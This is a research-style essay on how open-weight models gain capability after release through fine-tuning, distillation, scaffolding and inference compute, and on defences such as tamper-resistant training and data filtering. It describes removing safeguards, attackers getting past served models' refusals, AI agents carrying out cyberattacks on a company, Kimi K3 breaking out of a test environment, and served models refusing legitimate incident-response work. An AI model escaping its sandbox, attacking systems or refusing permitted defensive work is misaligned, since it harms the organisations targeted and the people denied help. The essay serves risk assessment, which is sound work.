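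Alibaba could have foreseen some of the improvement. In November 2024, two months after it released Qwen2.5, it published QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size that scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's comparison. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B without R1's examples, and the model reached 47.0%. A developer with strong training methods and a few more months might have found about half of the gain. Training on R1's worked solutions, which nobody could have used in September 2024, raised the model's score to 72.6%.

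By contrast, extra training barely helped when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to reason, whereas Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 had received little such training. If so, the largest surprises should come when somebody invents a type of training that the published model never had. A developer that has already applied the best known methods to its model has less reason to worry about others using them, but it can't predict the effects of future methods any better than anyone else can.

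None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The gain on GPQA Diamond suggests that distillation improves scientific reasoning generally, which could be useful for harmful purposes, but the papers didn't test for such uses. The case shows that later training can raise a published model's ability quickly and cheaply, but not that it made these models dangerous.

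People can also use the answers of any strong new model to train older ones. A provider such as Anthropic can try to detect and block competitors that train on its models' answers. But if the stronger model is open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can generate as many training examples as they like.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer that can't control later fine-tuning might try to make it less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called TAR, which starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of biological weapons.

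The developer then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the knowledge, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. After the simulated attack, the developer measures how well it worked and changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. This process repeats 750 times. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

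λ₁ × average of L_attack(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_attack is high when a simulated attacker has succeeded, and L_retain is high when the model has lost general ability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. With one version of L_attack, the model learned to disrupt only the start of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Another version, which pushed the model towards uncertain answers on the dangerous subject, eventually hindered the attacker throughout the attack.

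Tamirisa and colleagues tested the TAR safeguard on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With the other safeguards in the main comparison, the attacks restored the score to between 61% and 66%. Most attacks used 500 fine-tuning steps.

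The protection reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biological, chemical and cybersecurity versions. Some attacks still succeeded, particularly those that differed from the simulated ones. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model and 72.5% with the ordinary one.

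In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which re-examined TAR and another defence. They found that small changes in how an attack was run could defeat protections that had looked durable. Their main point was that a developer that tests its defence against too few attacks can easily mislead itself and its readers.

Later tests mostly support the critique. In the *TamperBench* experiments, a published TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 below the unprotected version's. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also gave more wrong answers. When the researchers applied TAR themselves, it slightly reduced average harmfulness on one of three models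 and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven defences they applied withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. These experiments measured willingness to answer harmful requests, so they don't directly test TAR's stronger results on suppressing knowledge.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After careful tuning, one defence reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might keep a well-meaning company from accidentally damaging the safeguards, but it would do little to stop somebody determined to remove them.

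Casper and colleagues compare developers' claims about their defences with independent tests. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Suppressed knowledge also tends to remain in the weights. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some leading methods for making models forget.

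### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, the developer can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strict version discarded any document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

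The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves but cover biology related to weapons. They removed many questions that models could answer from the choices alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. On a harder format that didn't show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack, for more than ten times as long as models protected by the post-training methods in the comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training protections.

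This is much better than earlier defences, but the attack was still small. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors. The million-dollar attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could afford far more. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether attackers would have trouble finding suitable data. The number of steps a model withstands is therefore mainly useful for comparing defences. To estimate risk, a developer has to work out how much money, skill and access to data an attacker would need to carry out those steps.

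Filtered models can also give dangerous answers without any change to their weights. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions on dangerous biology well. A user could do the same by connecting the model to a search engine or a library of papers. A further safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using such passages as long as nobody tampered with the model. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and added passages together.

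This weakness may matter less than it appears. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if a search tool can find the dangerous information, because a person could use the tool directly. But a capable model might combine information from many papers and apply it to a problem that its user doesn't understand. Human experts search their own subject better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge would be a worse assistant even with access to good sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

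Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere and had no apparent effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear how to filter out knowledge of hacking, since people who defend computer systems need much of it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering alone.

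### Tests of filtering in 2026

Filtering training data can also work outside language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that learn patterns in proteins and might one day help somebody design a more dangerous virus. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving them, and the effect was greater for larger models. If this trend continues, filtering might become more useful as models grow, though these results may not carry over to chatbots.

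Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. During the original training, they periodically adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting text on an unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved with model size. The largest open-weight models have more than a thousand times as many parameters, so it is too early to rely on the method for a frontier release.

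*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that even if a model lacks some knowledge, an attacker won't necessarily find that knowledge hard to restore. How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights are arranged, which can differ between two models that give the same answers.

The researchers tested the argument on the *Deep Ignorance* models by changing the internal scale of the weights. After fine-tuning, a strictly filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on dangerous biology if it had been rescaled. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction lowered its score by 17.3 points. An evaluator who tried only one standard attack could therefore overestimate how well filtering protects a model, or judge a model resistant when it still contains the dangerous knowledge.

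Filtering can still be useful despite these results, because a delay of several months or a higher cost can deter some attackers and give other people time to prepare. But the developer should measure its own model's resistance with a range of attacks, instead of assuming the model is safe because certain documents were missing from its training data.

### Which later changes a test can foresee

The objection that derivatives escape the gate is weakest for models with their safeguards removed, although these seem the most alarming. Thousands of them are in circulation, but the developer could have made close equivalents in an afternoon and tested them before release. If it publishes a model that is dangerous without refusals, either its testing or its decision was bad, and a stricter gate would address both problems.

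A stricter test can also cover capabilities that fine-tuning could add at the time of testing. If a developer relies on filtering its training data, it can fine-tune the model on the documents it removed and measure how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge. It can do this more easily than most attackers because it already has those documents. It can also try reinforcement learning and train the model on outputs from the best available models.

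The objection is much stronger for additions that depend on inventions made after release. Tamper-resistant training has not reliably prevented them, and the evidence for filtering training data concerns missing knowledge rather than general reasoning. Deleting documents on weapons doesn't stop someone from later training the model to be better at mathematics or science, and a developer would not want to prevent that, since legitimate users benefit too. Within four months of Qwen2.5's release, a stronger teacher model had made it possible to train a much more capable model from the same weights Alibaba had tested.

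## How new scaffolding and more inference compute change a model

People can also get more out of a published model without changing its weights. They can connect it to better tools, let it reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best result. These methods may considerably improve what people can do with the same weights the developer tested.

### How the same weights do more

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It cannot look anything up, run a program or remember an earlier conversation. Scaffolding adds these abilities. When the model writes a request to search the web or run a command, the surrounding software carries it out and puts the result into the model's next prompt. The software can also provide memory by saving notes and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. An agent loop repeats the cycle of request and result, so a model that has written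 a faulty program can receive the error message and try to fix it.

More inference compute can pay for longer reasoning or for more attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 99% chance in a hundred. This is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy when the task is to open a locked file but difficult when it is to give sound medical advice.

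People who run their own copy of a model can make these changes without the developer's consent, because they choose the software around it and how long it runs. Tse and colleagues treat the deployment environment as a separate component of risk, because changing it can make a model more dangerous even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and some kinds of fine-tuning. The original papers used different benchmarks, so their gains could not be compared directly. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the gains into a common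 unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores s on a benchmark, and scores s* with the new technique. Let C′ be the amount of training compute that a model of the same kind would need to score s* without the technique. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would have.

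One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a few problems solved step by step and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. Google had trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took nearly nine times as much computing (540/62). On a set of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the smaller model's score more than switching to the larger model did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 9. The technique required no training, but each answer took up to ten times as much computing because the model wrote more.

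An agent called LATS, which tries several possible actions and learns from its failures, gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming benchmark. GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train, which implies that LATS helped more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though it also used about 80 times as much inference compute. Making many more attempts could help even more. A 300-million-parameter version of the programming model AlphaCode did better with a million attempts at each problem than a 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

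These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments. They think their PaLM comparison overstates the gain because Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size, and they found smaller gains with newer models. Researchers also tend to report benchmarks on which their own technique does well. More fundamentally, many agent tasks are impossible for a model without scaffolding, however much compute went into training it. No value of C′ exists for these tasks, so the compute-equivalent gain can't measure how much scaffolding helps with them, even though they are the tasks where it matters most.

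Later work has done little to fix this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows the gain to vary with the size of the training run, but does so for training methods, not scaffolding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold when improvements after the main training are included. This implies that those improvements add a factor of about three a year. But that factor describes the best models of each year and includes fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much one fixed set of weights gains from scaffolding.

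### A hacking agent improved for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker with a small budget could do with an open-weight model. The agent combined Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, with existing scaffolding for capture-the-flag challenges. The main test had 36 challenges from a competition for high school students, and another 54 were available for practice. With up to 20 rounds of action and feedback, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test challenges in a single attempt.

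The researchers then allowed themselves eight hours on one specialised processor, which cost less than $36 to rent. They compared five ways of spending it:

- making more attempts at each challenge
- allowing more rounds within an attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after each failure
- having the model search for a better workflow on the practice challenges
- fine-tuning the model on its own 33 successful practice attempts.

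Only fine-tuning changed the weights. Wei and colleagues gave the agent no help from people or a stronger model, to ensure that any improvement came from the model itself.

The best result was more than 40% above the baseline, which implies that the agent solved over 81% of the challenges. Revising the instructions worked best. Making more attempts also helped a great deal, though each attempt added less than the one before.

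The comparison somewhat favors the improved agent, because the baseline counts one attempt and the best results allow several. Whether an attacker can use the extra attempts depends on the target. Someone trying to decrypt a copied file can retry as often as they like, while a login page may lock the account after a few failures. In the second case only the first attempt counts, and the methods that improve it, such as fine-tuning or searching for a workflow, used more compute and produced smaller gains.

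Wei and colleagues conclude that a one-off audit with fixed settings is misleading, because an attacker would change those settings. They list seven earlier assessments, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and two government institutes. None included revising the instructions, improving the workflow or letting the model train on its own successes. At a minimum, they want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

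The study is a strong argument against weak audits but a weaker one against testing only before release. Its methods built on techniques that other researchers had mostly published by 2024, and Alibaba could have spent the same $36 before uploading the model. The study shows that a quick test can badly underestimate a model on the day of its release, but not how much further the model would improve with scaffolding invented later.

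### One model in different scaffolding

The choice of scaffolding can greatly change a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects scores for models run with different scaffolding, or "harnesses". OpenAI's GPT-5, on a medium setting, solved 46% of a set of software repair tasks with SWE-Agent and 12% with HAL Generalist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These are served models, and both kinds of scaffolding already existed, so the figures aren't evidence of improvement over time. But an evaluator who had used only HAL Generalist would have missed 34 points of GPT-5's score.

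It isn't always clear whether such a gap reflects good scaffolding or a bad setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same scaffolding and model scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Liu and Han also noticed that most earlier comparisons had run each combination only once, although an unchanged agent's score can vary by up to six points between runs. They tested seven models, most of them Chinese, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. They ran the models in three widely used kinds of scaffolding and repeated many of the runs. On the larger of their two sets of tasks, scores differed by no more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two kinds of scaffolding. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffolding changed about as many results as running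 the same agent again.

There were exceptions. OpenCode, an open-source product, did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did 14 points better than a much simpler alternative on the hardest tasks, though that difference is only six or seven tasks out of 45. No scaffolding was best for every model, so a tester can't choose one by reputation alone.

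Liu and Han also found that a tool can raise a score for the wrong reason. In early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

Results for other tasks and models vary widely. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models on general assistant tasks in which scaffolding changed a model's score by up to 28 points. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi-K2.7-Code did almost equally well on AI research tasks with all three kinds of scaffolding when judged by the best of three runs. Its average score changed more, so the scaffolding mainly made the model more consistent.

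In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of the scaffolding matter by adding tools, planning, memory management and helper agents to a minimal version. Together, these additions raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark that involves writing whole programs. Well-designed tools and specialised helpers gave the most reliable gains, while general-purpose helpers and summarising earlier work could lower the score.

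Scaffolding can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested models on 156 cases involving rules of conduct for banks. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of them correctly when the scaffolding included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to find the rules with a search tool. The scaffolding had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The results of a safety test may therefore depend on scaffolding as much as those of a capability test do.

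### More computing for each task

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied inference compute separately, giving served models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than testers normally allow. Their simple scaffolding summarised earlier work when the prompt became too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the main experiment's runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain for six models, with budgets in tokens per attempt.

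| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
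| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain because they varied greatly between models and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already generous. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it did not.

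The most worrying results were in hacking, for which McFadyen and colleagues used earlier data from a similar experiment. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this large test didn't find the most they could do. The researchers recommend reporting a curve of capability against compute instead of a single score. For an open-weight model, that curve would show what people could do with it as compute became cheaper.

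### Do the weights set a ceiling?

One objection is that the gains must eventually level off, because scaffolding can draw out only what the weights make possible. If a model has no chance of solving a task, a million attempts won't help. In the earlier notation, where W(T, B) is the best score anyone can reach with methods T and budget B, W would eventually stop rising for a fixed set of weights.

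Some evidence suggests that the gains from new scaffolding and more inference compute level off. Wei and colleagues found diminishing returns from both more attempts and more rounds, and their agent often got stuck repeating the same command. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the two oldest models stopped improving at mathematics sooner than most of the newer ones. Liu and Han cite a study that found no significant gain from 35 successive versions of one kind of scaffolding on a fixed model, although the last versions used nearly twice as many tokens. However, popular products can go through more than two versions a day, so 35 versions may cover only a few weeks.

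A plateau shows what happens as B grows while T stays the same, so it doesn't prove that the weights are the limit. A new method may raise the plateau. For example, an agent that repeats one command until its budget runs out might do better with software that detects the repetition and makes the agent try something else. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining several techniques, but they leave open whether the total improvement has a ceiling.

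Researchers could test whether a model has a performance ceiling by running the same weights every year with the newest scaffolding, each time increasing the inference budget until the score stops rising. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the model never came close to solving them all. If the score stopped rising at the same level for several years, that would be good evidence of a ceiling. Open-weight models are ideal for this because anyone can keep the original weights.

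No clear example of such a re-test has emerged for an open-weight model. Hu and colleagues come closest, because their ten models include the original DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, which they ran with scaffolding from 2026. But they compared two current kinds of scaffolding with each other, rather than with what was available when DeepSeek released the model, so their experiment can't show how much the model had gained since its release.

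### Testing with the best scaffolding available

Developers can reduce the problem by testing with the best current scaffolding, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This would probably have caught most of the improvement that Wei and colleagues found, but many developers do less. Meta tests with the scaffolding it plans to deploy. That is reasonable for a model the developer hosts, but other people choose the scaffolding for an open-weight model. OpenAI used simple scaffolding when it attacked gpt-oss.

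However, it is hard to know in advance which scaffolding is best. Liu and Han's results suggest that a developer should try several kinds with each model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds that more complex scaffolding isn't reliably more effective. Each combination of model and scaffolding also needs a large budget and repeated runs. Even a thorough developer will learn W only for the methods and budgets available in the year of testing.

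Developers' safety policies explain little about how they allow for improvements after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy only 25% on this criterion. The policy acknowledged the uncertainty but did not quantify it.

Records made at release could show whether current scaffolding is good enough for pre-release testing. A developer would publish its best score along with the scaffolding and budget used to reach it, and others would try to beat that score with the same model on the same tasks one and two years later. If they rarely improved on it by much, a careful test before release would be sufficient. Otherwise, developers would need to add a safety margin based on the typical improvement.

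### Models already trained as agents

New scaffolding may also add less to a model that has already learned to plan, use tools and check its work. *Thomson* (2026) offers some support for this. Combining four answers raised the average score of Alibaba's released version of Qwen3.5-397B by 6.1 points, but raised the score by only 2.0 points after further training. Hu and colleagues report that one elaborate scaffold beat a minimal one on software repair by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model.

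Easy benchmarks may explain part of this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the tasks in Liu and Han's larger set with every kind of scaffolding, which left little room for improvement. On more open-ended programming tasks, Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with stronger models making better use of complex scaffolding. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably.

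Training a model as an agent can make it more dependent on particular scaffolding. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on examples from one kind of scaffolding lost as much as 29 points when run with another, while the original models varied far less. A tester who used unfamiliar scaffolding with such a model might therefore seriously underestimate what it can do.

A better experiment would test one open-weight model before and after its training as an agent, running both versions with old and new scaffolding on tasks that neither comes close to completing. If the trained version gained less from the new scaffolding, developers could expect fewer surprises from models they had already trained thoroughly. Until someone runs this experiment, developers shouldn't use small gains in routine software repair to predict gains in long cyberattacks, which are much more like the open-ended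 tasks on which strong models gained most.

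## How rival models and defences change the risk of a released model

A published model's risk can change even if nobody alters it or finds better scaffolding for it. Criminals may switch to a newer, better model, or a software update may fix the weaknesses that the old model could exploit. Cheaper computers may let more people run the model. A risk estimate made at release therefore includes a forecast of what rival developers, attackers and defenders will do.

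### What a model enables and what it adds

A model's absolute risk is the harm it makes possible, whatever else is available, while its marginal risk counts only what it adds. Let H(S, D) be the expected yearly harm when attackers have a set of AI tools S and face defences D. For a model m that is not in S,

absolute risk = H({m}, D) − H(∅, D)

marginal risk = H(S ∪ {m}, D) − H(S, D)

Here {m} means that the model is the only AI tool anyone has, and ∅ means that nobody has any.

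A model's marginal risk can fall because the world has become more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would add 50 units of yearly harm to a world without AI tools, and that existing tools already add 45. If attackers use the best tool available, the model's absolute risk is 50 and its marginal risk is 5. A year later, a rival appears that would add 60. The old model's marginal risk falls to zero, but its absolute risk is still 50, and total yearly harm has risen from 50 to 60.

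Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
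6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then applied the steps to the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, some free, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for such searches, so they judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and defenders had few good options.

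The sixth step is especially important for an irreversible release. The low estimate for vulnerability searches was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Testing the weights cannot confirm any of these assumptions, and each could become false years after the release.

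The answer also depends on whether a developer compares publication with the tools people already have or with serving the same model through an API. For the API comparison, Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that the API's safeguards work, because a served model isn't automatically safe. They also warn that their steps don't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

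### How quickly rivals catch up

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability. Astral Codex Ten puts the general gap at about six months and describes it as stable, while Hedlin thinks it is narrowing.

When rivals catch up quickly, any one release can add only limited harm. If a model adds harm a each month, and an equally useful rival would have appeared after L months anyway, the release adds about a × L in total. With a = 2 and L = 5, that is 10 units, compared with 120 over five years without a rival. A developer that ignores its competitors may therefore set the break-even probability for publishing much too low. But a release can also speed up its rivals, as DeepSeek-R1 did when its answers helped to improve older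 models, and the total should then include some of the harm from those rivals.

For attackers, a served model is only a partial substitute for a published one. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* quotes Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, as saying that hackers want Western models but have to work much harder to get past their safeguards. Some manage it, including one group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese company's systems.

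Attackers must also be able to afford the newer model. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run, whereas DeepSeek's models were popular partly because they were cheap. A huge model may therefore do little to reduce the marginal risk of a weaker one that runs on modest hardware.

Newer models may also be less useful for causing the harm in question. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. If other developers do the same, older models could remain the best free hacking tools for longer, and their marginal risk would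 then stop falling.

### gpt-oss after its release

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 partly by arguing that the model was similar to other open-weight models in biology and weak at hacking. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss completed none of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints. Much stronger open-weight models appeared within a year. According to CBS News, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but concedes that the best closed models are still ahead overall. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at the AI Security Institute, but did not try to break into other companies' websites.

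These tests were different, so their results can't be compared precisely, but they suggest that a well-funded attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to choose gpt-oss. An attacker with little money might still consider it, because Kimi K3 has about 23 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. For that attacker, the relevant rivals are newer models of similar or smaller size, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. A fair comparison would require repeating OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning on both models.

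The absolute risk of gpt-oss has probably risen in the same period, because people can now run it with hacking software that did not exist in 2025. One such framework, ARTEX, can connect to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Common software for running open-weight models locally offers this interface. OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss would add little has therefore held up better than its evidence about what the model could do. This is only partly good news, since gpt-oss now adds less mainly because other developers have published more capable models.

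### Attacks with a DeepSeek model

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a group with links to China had used ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack valuable targets in a large spying campaign (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence firms.

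CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations, and told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the larger figure includes apparent intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

A person chose ARTEX's targets and gave it instructions at important points. Its main agent passed work to other agents, which planned the attack, ran commands and recorded their findings in a shared store. The techniques were mostly familiar, but the pace was new. The Vanguard USA reports that ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard.

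It is harder to say how much DeepSeek's openness contributed. The group had been active since 2021, and ARTEX also works with served models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attackers may have run downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own service. If they used the service, DeepSeek could in principle have blocked them, and the campaign would be evidence of weak safeguards on a served model.

Other reports leave similar doubts. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work, but a before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an individual attacker who used both Chinese and Western models. Together, these cases are good evidence that AI helps attackers, but weaker evidence that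 attackers would have achieved much less without published weights.

### New tools and cheaper hardware

ARTEX also made models that were already public more useful to attackers. Since late August 2026, Google's researchers have seen several groups use it, including criminals seeking ransoms. Its author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, along with a paid edition. A developer that publishes weights therefore cannot count on anyone being able to remove from circulation the dangerous software that people later build around them.

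Cheaper hardware raises risk more gradually. Suppose running Kimi K3 costs 16 times what a criminal group would pay, and the cost halves every year. The group could afford it after four years. By then, a smaller model might do the same work for less, in which case Kimi K3 would add little risk. Falling costs would still have given more criminals this level of ability, so total risk could rise even if no old model's marginal risk did.

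### Defences and the Hugging Face investigation

Better defences can reduce both the absolute and marginal risk of a model, but only if people adopt them. In one ARTEX intrusion, the attackers got into a Greek government body's email with keys from a 2022 copy of its mail directory. The organisation had probably never replaced the keys. Replacing them would have closed that route to any attacker, with or without AI.

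Open-weight models can also help defenders directly. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on the company, served models refused much of the work, but its staff could use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The served models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). With GLM-5.2, the staff reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this took hours instead of days and kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in the company's own systems. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models when the two companies made contact.

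The marginal comparison applies to benefits as well as risks. Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run itself, but another open-weight model might have worked as well as GLM-5.2. A hosted model with special access for security staff might also have done much of the work. Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

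### Many small increases

Judging releases by marginal risk has a serious weakness, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. Tse and colleagues, like OpenAI's gpt-oss researchers, worry that small increases in risk could compound into a large one.

Suppose that public models cause 100 units of expected harm a year and that a rule permits any release that adds less than 10%. Each new model adds 8%. If d is the share of harm that remains after defences improve between releases, the expected harm after n releases is

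H(n) = 100 × (1.08 × d)^n

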